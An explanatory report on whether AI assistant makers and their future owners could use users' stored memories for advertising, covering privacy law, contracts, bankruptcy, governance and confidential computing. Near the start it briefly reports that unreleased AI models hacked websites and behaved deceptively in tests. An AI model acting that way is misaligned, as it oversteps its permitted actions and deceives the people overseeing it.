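The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026, and a spokesperson has confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency sent the demands on 14 October and that each runs to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and records of the companies' privacy policies.

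On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies have received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency has not named them.

The FTC is using these demands to gather evidence and has not accused either company of breaking a privacy promise. The inquiry grew out of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and none of the reported demands concerns ads or memory specifically. Still, the FTC could find a broken promise by comparing the privacy policies with the marketing.

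The inquiry is also an example of the political risk. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs a new AI group that President Trump created. Anthropic has told investors it expects to keep facing a disproportionate share of the government's scrutiny. States can act separately, and on 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users about ChatGPT's safety.

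### What California and other states add

California's privacy law limits new uses of data even when a company has broken no promise. The company's use of personal information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the state's regulations, the original purpose must match what an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. Someone who installs a flashlight app, for example, would not expect it to collect their location. If a use fails these tests, the company needs the consumer's consent.

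Under the regulations, what people expect depends on their relationship with the company, the kind of information, how the company obtained it, and how clearly it explained its plans. These factors favor Irene. She told her assistant how much she owed so that it could make a repayment plan, and a line about "advertising" deep in a privacy policy would do little to change what she expected. The same limit applies to the software's inferences about her.

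California's better-known right to opt out of the "sale" or "sharing" of data would not help her here, because it covers ads based on what a person does across different companies' services. An assistant that chooses ads from its own memories doesn't need data from other companies.

California has begun to enforce the limit on unexpected uses. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, partly for giving advertisers the titles of articles that could suggest a reader's diagnosis. But Irene could not enforce the limit herself, because the law lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches.

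About twenty states now have general privacy laws. Many of them follow Virginia's, which requires a company to get consent before using data for a purpose that is neither necessary for nor compatible with the purposes it disclosed. This protects users if the company later decides to use their data differently, but a company can avoid the rule by disclosing a very broad purpose at the start. Utah and Iowa left this rule out of their laws.

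Some states protect health information more strictly. In Washington, a company must get consent before collecting or sharing more health data than it needs to provide the service a person asked for, and people can sue over violations. If Irene lived in Seattle, information about her pregnancy would be much better protected than information about her debt.

### Purpose limitation in the European Union

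Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), a company must specify its purposes when it collects personal data and may not later process the data for incompatible ones. The rule applies even if the company never promised to limit how it uses the data, and updating its privacy policy alone does not satisfy the rule.

A company that wants to use data for a new purpose can ask for consent. If it doesn't, and no specific law permits the new use, it has to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider. The table applies them to a case where Irene lives in Lisbon and her assistant's maker wants to use information about her debt to choose a loan ad.

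| Factor in Article 6(4) | How it applies to Irene |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, because she wanted help with a budget and not an offer of credit |
| Context, including the user's relationship with the company | She confided in an assistant that answers private questions |
| Nature of the data | Her debt is private but not in the GDPR's special categories; her pregnancy is health data, which is |
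| Possible consequences | She might borrow more on bad terms, or stop asking for help |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonyms | The company can hide her name from the lender, but its own system still uses her debt |

No single factor is decisive, and the list of factors isn't complete. A company could argue that ads pay for the free service and that no lender learns who the user is. That argument is stronger for a shelf bracket ad than for a loan ad, which looks incompatible on these facts.

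Even when a new use is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, the company also needs a legal basis for it. In Europe, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest" for generic ads but on consent for personalized ones. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice made it hard to justify personalized ads on a social network without consent.

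Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given, and the user must actively give it. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. A company needs explicit consent to use health data for ads. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Irene could also object at any time to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the company would have to stop, whatever its own interests. She could then ask the company to erase the data, although it could keep any it still needed for another lawful purpose. This means she could refuse ads based on her memories without losing the memory feature.

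Californians and people in the EU can also have inaccurate data corrected. Loomba and Leong note that this applies to mistakes an assistant saves about its user. If Irene's assistant wrongly updated "expecting a baby in October" to "has a newborn", she could have the note corrected before it led to ads for cribs.

### Combining data, and paying to refuse

The EU's Digital Markets Act also restricts companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent before it combines personal data from one of its designated platforms with data from its other services. If the user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose for a year. This rule is why Google has, since March 2024, let its European users choose whether to link its services.

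The rule would not stop an independent company from using its assistant's memories to choose ads in the same assistant. It would matter more if a gatekeeper bought the company. Amazon, for example, would then need Irene's consent to combine her chats with its records of her store purchases. DoubleClick's users had no such protection when Google bought DoubleClick.

A rule that requires consent is weak if people have to pay to refuse. In November 2023 Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to either agree to personalized ads or pay a monthly subscription. Meta pointed out that the Court of Justice had allowed for an alternative to such ads "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Privacy campaigners replied that people who can't afford the fee don't consent freely.

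The EU's data protection authorities mostly sided with the campaigners. In April 2024 they concluded that large platforms usually could not get valid consent by offering only those two options, and suggested adding a free version with less personalised ads. A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose ads that use less of their data, starting in January 2026.

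ChatGPT users can also pay to avoid ads, but they can turn off personalization for free. If OpenAI kept that option in Europe, it would avoid much of the objection to Meta's subscription. Its position would be weaker if only paying users could keep their memories out of ads.

### Proposals to loosen the European rules

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the package as a simplification that would save €5 billion by 2029. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes are not yet law. The European Parliament must still settle its own position before the institutions can negotiate a final text.

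The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected this. The rejection is good for users because, under the narrower definition, a company might have argued that memories stored under a code instead of a name were no longer personal data.

The Council was more generous to AI companies. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes its position as opening up personal data for AI training. The disputed provision, now Article 88bis, concerns the use of personal data "in the context of AI". The campaign group noyb argues that the provision would presume that a company's interests outweigh users' rights, even for old chats, and would leave users only their existing right to object (*EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*).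 White's milder description mentions clarifications of the legal basis for AI training and a need to maintain safeguards.

Noyb campaigns against the proposal in harsh terms, but its concern about the wording is reasonable. Companies use AI to choose ads, so one could argue that using Irene's memories to choose an ad happens "in the context of AI". The outcome would depend on whether the final text covers advertising and whether purpose limitation still applies in full. If Parliament accepts a broad version, a company in Europe might be able to offer an opt-out instead of asking for consent.

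### One change under both systems

Suppose that in spring 2029, Irene's assistant has three years of memories about her. Throughout that time, the company that makes it has promised not to use chats or memories to choose ads, but now the company wants to. It could email her that the change will take effect in a month unless she opts out. Or it could show her a screen with equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons and use her memories only if she agrees.

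| Rules | Email with an opt-out, and Irene does nothing | Clear request, and Irene agrees |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | The FTC could charge that using the old memories is unfair; the company would reply that she could easily have avoided it | Lawful if the screen is accurate |
| California | Probably unlawful, because the use is unexpected and silence is not consent | Lawful if the design does not manipulate her |
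| States that follow Virginia | Probably unlawful, because the new purpose conflicts with the one disclosed | Lawful |
| Utah or Iowa | No general state rule against the new purpose | Lawful |
| European Union | Almost certainly unlawful for the old memories | Lawful if she can refuse freely, with explicit consent for her pregnancy |

If the company had never promised to keep memories out of ads, the FTC would have little case against it. The outcome under California's test would also be less certain, since the company might have led users to expect ads. In the EU, the company would still have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one or get users' consent.

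The choice between the two methods also determines how many people's memories the company can use. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 users ignore any message, 60 would agree if asked and 40 would refuse. The company could then use the memories of 960 people with an opt-out, but only 60 with opt-in consent. If each of them brings in an extra $2 a year, the average over all users is $1.92 with the opt-out and $0.12 with opt-in consent. In the earlier model of when relaxing a promise pays, the threshold in the starting case was $1.05, so the change would be profitable only with the opt-out. However, fewer users would leave over a polite request, which would lower the threshold for opt-in consent.

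European fines can also be much larger than the FTC's settlements. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's main principles is 4% of worldwide yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which expects $35 billion in revenue in 2026, that would be $1.4 billion, or about $1.40 per weekly user. In the same model, a fine of that size would raise the threshold by only about 15 cents a year. An order to stop using the memories would be a greater deterrent, because it would take away the extra income.

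Some evidence suggests that companies treat people differently depending on which of these laws cover them. From May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, Everalbum let users in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington choose whether to turn on facial recognition. All three states had laws on biometric data. For everyone else, Everalbum left the feature on until April 2019, with no way to turn it off. The app and the business reasons for using people's faces were the same everywhere, so the difference in law is the most likely explanation.

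OpenAI offers personalized ads in ChatGPT in the United States but did not initially offer them in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Meta also excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea when it began using conversations with Meta AI to choose ads.

OpenAI gives no reason for the delay, and the GDPR may not fully explain it. OpenAI's exceptions include Switzerland, which has its own privacy law, but not the UK, whose rules are still close to the GDPR. OpenAI may also have wanted to test the ads in its largest market first. If it brings them to Europe under the present rules, a user in Lisbon should be asked for permission, even though an American user with the same stored memories was not.

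## Can a company bind its future owners?

Where the law doesn't require Irene's consent, she has to hope that her assistant's maker will limit what it and any later owner can do. Contracts, merger conditions and unusual share structures may last longer than a privacy policy. They can be compared by who can enforce them, who can amend them, and whether they survive a sale or bankruptcy.

### Putting the promise in a contract

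In October 2014 the social network Ello became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, to make its promises harder to break. Its new charter prohibited it from making money from ads or user data, according to The New York Times' *Ello Enshrines Ad-Free Status in Its Charter and Raises $5.5 Million* (2014). Ello said any new owners would have to comply too, Fortune (2014) reported.

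A charter mainly governs the relationship between a company and its shareholders. *Can Ello Legally Promise To Remain Ad-Free?*, an essay on the technology forum Slashdot, asked why Ello didn't make an irrevocable promise to users in its terms of service. Users could have enforced that promise as a contract, but such a contract needs careful drafting.

Suppose the terms of Irene's assistant include a promise never to apply a new policy to things she has already said. If they also contain a modification clause, the company could try to remove the promise later. American courts limit this somewhat. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that a phone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. Emailing her the new terms might be enough, though, so the original terms would have to exempt the promise from the modification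 clause. Even then, the company could ask her to agree to a replacement, as Limitless did when it made new terms a condition of using the Pendant.

She might also struggle to enforce the promise. Many American consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause, which requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually one customer at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), after a couple sued over a $30.22 charge on phones advertised as free. Few people would go to arbitration alone over $30 or a loan ad.

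A modification clause can also backfire on the company. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer sued the video rental chain for passing her film choices to Facebook. Blockbuster asked for arbitration, but the judge refused because Blockbuster had reserved the right to change its terms at any time, even for past disputes, which meant that its promise to arbitrate did not bind the company.

Harris relied on a federal law that sets damages of $2,500 for disclosing someone's video rentals. A contract can also set a fixed sum, so Irene wouldn't have to prove how much a loan ad had harmed her. Courts generally accept such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a harm that is hard to measure, but not if it is a punishment.

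In the starting case of the earlier model, damages of $100 per user would raise the threshold for extra yearly income per user from $1.05 to $11.58. If only one user in a hundred claimed the money, the threshold would be $1.16. Fixed damages therefore work much better if users can sue as a group or the company has to pay the damages automatically.

If another company buys the assistant's maker, the contract stays in force. A company that buys only the maker's assets can usually choose which obligations to take on, so the contract would have to forbid the maker from handing over the data unless the buyer accepts the promise.

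### How bankruptcy turns a promise into a debt

A bankrupt company can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. The law treats rejection as a breach, which gives the customer a claim for damages. If customers receive five cents on the dollar, Irene gets $5 for her $100 claim. The court can also sell the data "free and clear" of other people's claims, so the buyer may owe her nothing.

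Fixed damages might even weaken her position. Bankruptcy law can convert a right to have a promise kept into a claim for money, if money is an alternative remedy. The company could argue that $100 is the agreed price of breaking its promise. The contract should state that the payment doesn't replace her right to stop the new use, although a court might not accept this.

A limit on the company's rights in the data may outlast a promise about its behavior. In its 23andMe opinion, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri cited a case about certificates that farmers held in a cooperative. The cooperative's bylaws required its board to approve any sale of the certificates, and bankruptcy did not remove that requirement. The court also quoted the Supreme Court's principle that a bankruptcy estate "cannot possess anything more than the debtor itself did outside bankruptcy."

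If Irene had licensed the company to use her chats only to help her, it might have no right to use them for ads, and so no right to sell that use to a new owner. But judges might not apply this reasoning to chats, because American law doesn't generally treat people as the owners of information about themselves.

A clause that required the company to delete everything if it became insolvent would probably fail, because bankruptcy law lets a company sell its property despite terms that would take the property away upon insolvency. A clause that applied to every sale, whether or not the company was bankrupt, would have a better chance.

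### What Google accepted in order to buy Fitbit

When Google wanted to buy Fitbit, which makes wristbands that track health and exercise, the European Commission obtained a promise that Google couldn't change on its own. The Commission was worried about competition, because even more data would make Google's ads harder for rivals to match. It left users' privacy to the GDPR, as the Commission's *Mergers* (2020) explains.

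Google promised not to use Europeans' health and fitness data from Fitbit for ads. The promise includes anything Google derives from the data, so it also covers inferences. The European Commission attached detailed requirements to its approval:

- Google must keep the data separate from any data its ad systems can use.
- It must record which employees get access and why, and confirm that they don't report to the ads business.
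- A monitoring trustee, an outside organization with access to Google's records and staff, must audit the access records every six months.
- Users must be able to refuse to let other Google services, such as Search and YouTube, use the data.

If Google broke the promise about ads, the approval would no longer apply, and the Commission could impose fines. Google can ask the Commission to change the terms, but only in exceptional circumstances. The commitments last until December 2030, and the Commission can extend the ads commitment by up to ten years.

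The law firm Linklaters pointed out that this was the first time the Commission had accepted a "data silo" as a condition. It also warned that nothing would replace the commitments if the problem outlasted them (Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*), and someone's heart-rate data from 2021 will still be personal in 2031.

Fitbit's users can't enforce the commitments themselves. The fast dispute procedure in the commitments is for app developers and device makers who lose technical access. Users depend on the Commission and the trustee, which is the London branch of ING Bank, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. Google proposes and pays the trustee, but the Commission must approve the choice. Robotics Law Journal (2021) reported that an official at the European consumer group BEUC doubted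 that a trustee could ensure compliance with such a complex separation of data. The trustee must appoint a technical expert, which partly answers that concern.

Google is not known to have broken the commitments, but outsiders have little evidence either way because the trustee reports to the Commission. Google tells users that it keeps Fitbit data separate from its ads, but this is only the company's own account.

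The commitments have already outlasted Fitbit's separate accounts. Google postponed the end of these accounts several times before setting a final deadline of 19 May 2026, according to heise online's *Google postpones Google account requirement for Fitbit users again*. Google's general privacy policy now covers people who use Fitbit through a Google account, according to Google's *FAQs on privacy*. But the commitments provided for the move to Google accounts and require Google to keep the transferred data in the restricted store.

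A bigger weakness may be the definition of the protected data, which covers readings from the devices' sensors and information that users type into Google's or Fitbit's own health apps. In October 2026 Google announced a partnership with Flo, an app that tracks periods and stages of pregnancy, and said it was working to sync Flo with its Google Health app (TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*). Data from another company's app doesn't clearly fit the definition, so the Fitbit commitments might not require Google to keep Flo's data out of ads, though it may well do so anyway.

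If Irene told Gemini about her pregnancy, these commitments wouldn't apply, because she hadn't used a Fitbit device or a health app. They also protect only people in Europe, including visitors who use the health apps there for more than 30 days in a row.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, as Ello was. In Delaware, where they are registered, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. But users can't sue if the directors get that balance wrong. Only shareholders can, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

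Shareholders and the board can also amend the charter. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed a simple majority of shareholders to drop a company's public benefit status, unless the charter requires a larger one. A charter ban on ads, like Ello's, therefore lasts only while enough shareholders support it.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also controls OpenAI. Under the October 2025 restructuring, it appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them, so it could in theory replace a board that approved a harmful use of memories of users. But the foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and none of the powers OpenAI has described concerns user data specifically.

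The Foundation also received about 26% of the operating company's shares, so it gains if ads make the company more valuable. OpenAI began testing ads less than four months later. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the new structure, so they could object if OpenAI weakened the Foundation's control, but it is not clear that these commitments would let them object to a new use of memories.

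At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share held through their company. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to gain from ads than the OpenAI Foundation does. Neither the trustees nor the founders have a known duty to protect users' data. The Trust already existed when Anthropic decided in 2025 to train on consumers' chats.

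The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. The founders lose their control once the number of them in their holding company has been below three for 90 days. That could happen within the five years that Anthropic may keep some chats, since founders sometimes leave, as WhatsApp's did.

These structures could still help in a sale, because directors who don't answer mainly to investors can turn down a buyer or insist on privacy terms. But after a full takeover, the new owner can usually replace the directors and the charter. In a bankruptcy, a reorganization plan can cancel the old shares and their special voting rights, and control can pass to creditors who want their money back.

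### Duties and control outside the company

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies have duties like those of doctors and lawyers. These professionals are fiduciaries, which means they must act in the interests of clients who confide in them and can't easily check their work. An assistant resembles a doctor or lawyer more than most online services do, since Irene asks it for advice and can't see what influenced the answer.

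Neil Richards, who later became the ombudsman in the 23andMe case, developed a similar idea with Woodrow Hartzog in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their rule would prohibit companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trusted them. It would probably allow an ad for shelf brackets but forbid using Irene's debt to sell her an expensive loan, even if she had clicked "agree".

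Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users reveal more and look at more ads. Doctors, by contrast, don't usually earn most of their income by helping other businesses market to their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as limiting targeted ads or breaking up dominant companies.

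Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That deals with the legal conflict, but a company that depends on ads would still have a reason to do only what the duty required. The criticism is weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions.

A duty set by law would outlast most voluntary promises. A new owner would have to obey the same law, and under Judge Walsh's ruling on 23andMe, bankruptcy probably wouldn't override it. But a company can't pass such a law itself, and if it only promised loyalty in a contract, it would have to settle the questions Walsh raised about enforcing Richards's proposal.

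A data trust could resolve some of those questions. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their legal rights over data and have a trustee manage them. A trustee acting for a million users could negotiate with an assistant's maker and afford to sue it. This might work better in Europe, where people have more rights to pool. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent trust for data from a planned neighborhood, but abandoned the neighborhood project in 2020.

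A company could also have an independent organization hold the encryption keys to users' stored chats and release them only for agreed purposes. If the company were sold, the key holder would refuse to release the keys until the new owner accepted the old limits. This protects only stored text, because the company could still copy what it reads while answering a question.

The key holder would need secure funding, and could itself go bankrupt. A nonprofit would be safer, since creditors generally can't force one into bankruptcy. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that a nonprofit that files voluntarily can sell property only as allowed by the other laws that govern transfers by nonprofits.

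| Limit | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | After a sale | In bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract promise | Users | The company, unless the contract prevents it | Lasts if the buyer takes on the contract | May become a claim for money |
| Fitbit commitments | European Commission | The Commission, at Google's request | Not spelled out if Google sells Fitbit | Untested |
| Public benefit charter | Large shareholders | Board and shareholders | The new owner can change it | A plan can replace it |
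| Control by a nonprofit or trust | That body | Depends on the company's rules | Ends if the buyer takes full control | A plan can cancel it |
| Legal duty of loyalty | Whoever the law names | Lawmakers | Lasts | Probably lasts |
| Independent key holder | The key holder | The key holder and the company together | Lasts if the contract requires it | Probably lasts if the keys stay outside the company |

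### A clause that could pass all four tests

A company that wanted to bind its future owners could combine several of these limits. Its contract with Irene might include these terms:

1. The company receives only a license to use her chats and memories, and anything inferred from them, to answer her and keep the service secure.
2. These limits apply permanently to everything she says while they are in force. The company can change the terms only for later conversations.
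3. She can agree to a new use of old information, but only on a separate screen that an independent key holder has approved. If she refuses, she keeps the service.
4. Nobody may buy the company or its data without signing the same terms. If no buyer signs, the key holder destroys the keys.
5. If the company breaks these terms, it automatically pays each affected user $100. Users and the key holder can also go to court, including as a group, to stop the new use.

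Both Irene and the key holder could enforce this clause, the company couldn't weaken it alone, and a buyer would have to accept it. The clause is least certain to hold in bankruptcy, because a judge might treat the license as an ordinary promise or order the key holder to cooperate. But a buyer would take a legal risk and would need the keys to read the stored chats.

The clause would reduce what some buyers would pay. Suppose an assistant has 50 million users, and a buyer expects to earn an extra $2 a year from each by using its memories of them to choose ads. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth $20 per user today, or $1 billion in total. A buyer with that plan would offer up to $1 billion less, while a buyer that wanted only subscription income might offer the same as before. TTAM accepted extra privacy terms and still made the highest offer for 23andMe, though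 TTAM's founder was buying back her own company.

The company would also lose flexibility. It would have to ask each user before using old chats to train a new model or to provide a helpful feature that nobody had thought of when the user signed up, such as a warning about a recalled medicine. Staff would have to track which terms applied to each memory and to every summary made from it. Lenders might offer smaller loans against data that they couldn't freely sell.

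Lawyers often advise companies to avoid promises that limit what they can do later. After the ombudsman's report on 23andMe, Loeb & Loeb told companies to check old promises such as "We don't share your data" and make sure they were "qualified and not overstated" in light of future deals. That is sensible advice for a company that may want to sell itself, but it leads to promises that protect users less.

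A company could adopt the clause most easily while it was young and had few chats to give up. Ello's investors put in $5.5 million as it wrote its ban on ads into its charter, so they knew about the limit when they invested. OpenAI would have to ask investors to accept a limit that didn't exist when they bought their shares.

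## Can technology make later reuse impossible?

A company's new owner can break a contract that limits data use and pay the damages, but it can't use data it can't read. Encryption kept WhatsApp messages private in this way after Facebook bought the company. An assistant's memories are harder to protect with encryption because WhatsApp's servers only pass messages on, while a model needs readable text to help a user with something like paying off debt.

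Homomorphic encryption could, in theory, let a computer process data without decrypting it. But in a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic concludes that the method isn't yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need. So the text has to be readable somewhere, and Irene's privacy depends on who controls that place. Three designs make the text readable in different places. To compare them, suppose her assistant has saved the note "has $14,000 of credit card debt", and she now asks whether she can afford a new sofa.

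### Keeping the memory on the phone

In the simplest design, Irene's phone saves the note in its own storage. When she asks about the sofa, the phone searches its notes, finds the one about the debt and adds it to her question. A small model on the phone then writes the answer, and the company receives nothing.

Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June, finds personal details through an index of the user's messages, emails and photos that stays on the device. But Apple's servers handle requests that are too complex for a phone, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

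The conversations also leave the phone. Siri's new app copies them between devices through Apple's iCloud service and keeps them forever by default, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*. Users can choose to keep them for 30 days or one year instead. Apple describes the copying as private but doesn't specify in its announcement whether the copies are end-to-end encrypted.

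A phone can also be hacked. In October 2026 Google announced AISeal, which is meant to protect the personal data that AI uses on an Android phone even if an attacker takes over the operating system (ケータイ Watch, *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護*, 2026).

Most assistants store memories on servers rather than on the user's device. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons: a growing memory can become too big for one device, the memory can be lost if a phone breaks, and people want to use the same assistant on several devices.

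### Encrypting the memory but reading it on ordinary servers

Irene's phone could instead create a key, encrypt the note and store only the scrambled version on the company's server. When she asks about the sofa, the phone fetches the note, decrypts it and sends the readable text with her question. (It could also send the key and let the server decrypt the note.) An ordinary server passes the text to the model, returns the answer and is supposed to keep no readable copy.

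Between Irene's questions, the company has nothing it can read. Someone who copied its database, or bought it in a bankruptcy, would get only scrambled text. But while the server is answering her, the company can read everything the model processes.

Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss email company Proton, seems to follow this pattern. A commenter in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* points out that Proton encrypts stored chats but has access to the text beforehand.

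How quickly a new owner could read the old notes depends on how the assistant retrieves them. If it supplies the whole list with every question, as many assistants apparently do, Irene's first question after the sale exposes all her notes. If it fetches only a few each time, the owner sees them gradually. For example, if each question reveals a random 5% of her notes, the owner has seen a share of 1 − 0.95ⁿ after *n* questions, which is 40% after ten and 92% after fifty.

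### Reading the memory in protected hardware

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The scrambled note is still stored on the company's disk, but the server decrypts it only in an isolated area that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts this area's memory and blocks access by the server's operating system and administrators.

Irene's phone can't see the server, so it needs proof that the protected area is real and that the right software is running in it. Remote attestation provides this proof. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the procedure for WhatsApp's AI features, such as summaries of unread messages. Somewhat simplified, it has these steps:

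1. Before Meta uses a new version of the server software, it calculates the version's measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It sends the fingerprint to a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs and dates the entry.
2. When a server starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip measures the software that loads first. Each layer of software then checks the next one before running it.
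3. The phone asks for a connection and sends a new random number.
4. Software in the protected area creates a pair of keys. It sends the phone the public key and never lets the private one out.
5. The chip signs a report about the software and the new key.
6. The phone checks the report and sends Irene's text only if every check succeeds.

The signed report can be written as

σ = Sign꜀(*m*, *H*(*pk*), *H*(*b*))

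where *c* is a secret signing key unique to the chip, *m* is the measurement and *pk* is the new public key. *H* is a function that turns data into a fingerprint, and *b* is a bundle containing the phone's random number and the signatures from Cloudflare's log.

Each part rules out a different trick. AMD's certificate for the chip shows that the signature came from genuine hardware. The fingerprint of *pk* shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, so the company can't intercept the data on the way. The random number proves that the report is new, not a copy of an earlier one. The log's signature shows that Meta registered this version of the software before using it. If Meta secretly added a line that copied Irene's text to an advertising database, *m* would change, the log would have no matching entry, and her phone would not send anything.

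WhatsApp's phone app sends messages over this connection. In a system with lasting memory, the phone would also send the key that unlocks Irene's stored notes. Software in the protected area would decrypt the debt note, pass it to a model in similarly protected hardware, return the answer and discard the key.

The company could still learn something by watching which records its server reads from disk. Kaviani and colleagues explain that assistants fetch the memories most similar to a question, so seeing which ones they fetch can reveal nearly as much as the question itself. Suppose the server stored record 212 just after an email from a card issuer arrived. If it fetches record 212 whenever Irene asks about money, the company can guess what the record is about without decrypting it.

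Opal, the system that Kaviani and colleagues built, hides this pattern with a technique called oblivious RAM. For every question, it reads a fixed number of encrypted blocks, including irrelevant and dummy ones, so the disk activity looks the same whatever she asks. It also detects if the company swaps in an old copy of the store, such as one from before Irene deleted a note.

In tests on invented personal data, Opal answered a question in 2.27 seconds, about twice as fast as a secure alternative that loads the user's whole memory each time, and its infrastructure cost one-nineteenth as much. Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and an unnamed major AI provider is considering the system for millions of users.

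### Which services protect lasting memory

The best-known private AI services were built for single requests, and most of them protect Irene's debt only by forgetting it.

| Service | After answering | Lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Discards the data | Personal index stays on the device; Siri chats sync through iCloud |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Discards the data | Announced in September 2026 as a planned feature |
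| Meta's Private Processing | Discards the data | None on the server |
| Confer | Keeps chats in encrypted form | Stored chats, with keys held by the user |

Apple set the pattern in 2024 with *Private Cloud Compute*, which requires that servers use personal data only to answer the request and not keep it afterwards, even for debugging. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers and kept that rule, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

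Google's system also discards the user's data at the end of a session, according to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a lasting memory that works across devices, which would change that. Kaviani and colleagues describe it as encrypted storage that the server decrypts inside a protected area for each request. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reported it as a plan, so it isn't yet protecting anyone's memories.

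Meta's Private Processing stores nothing on the server between messages, so the phone has to resend the earlier part of a conversation with every new message. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta AI, uses this system. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that Meta doesn't save the conversations, so users can't return to them later. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) concludes that Incognito Chat is safer than an ordinary chat for a sensitive question. However, Irene would have to explain her debt again each time.

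Confer, a small service from Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, comes closest to making later reuse impossible. It combines confidential computing with stored chats that only the user's devices can unlock. Marlinspike has agreed to build Confer's technology into Meta AI. Particle News reported that neither side had given technical details, so it's unclear whether the technology will cover Meta AI's memories.

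None of these systems covers the ordinary memories of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which their makers can read.

### What a new owner could still do

Suppose a company that lives on advertising buys the maker of Irene's assistant in 2029 and wants to use her memories to choose ads.

| What the owner tries | Memory on the phone | User's key, ordinary servers | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
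| Reading old memories while she isn't using the assistant | Fails | Fails | Fails unless it breaks the hardware |
| Reading them when she asks a question | Fails if the phone answers alone | Works for whatever the server receives | Fails while the software is unchanged |
| Releasing an update that copies them | Works | Works | Works, though a server update should appear in the log |
| Using them for ads without copying them | Works after an update | Works | Works after an update |
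| Withdrawing the private version | Works | Works | Works |

Encryption best protects people who stop using the assistant. If Irene stops on the day of the sale and deletes her key, no new privacy policy or bankruptcy sale can make her stored notes readable. If she keeps using it, the privacy of every new conversation depends on software that the new owner controls. So does the privacy of her old notes, because her phone will supply the key to them the next time she asks a question.

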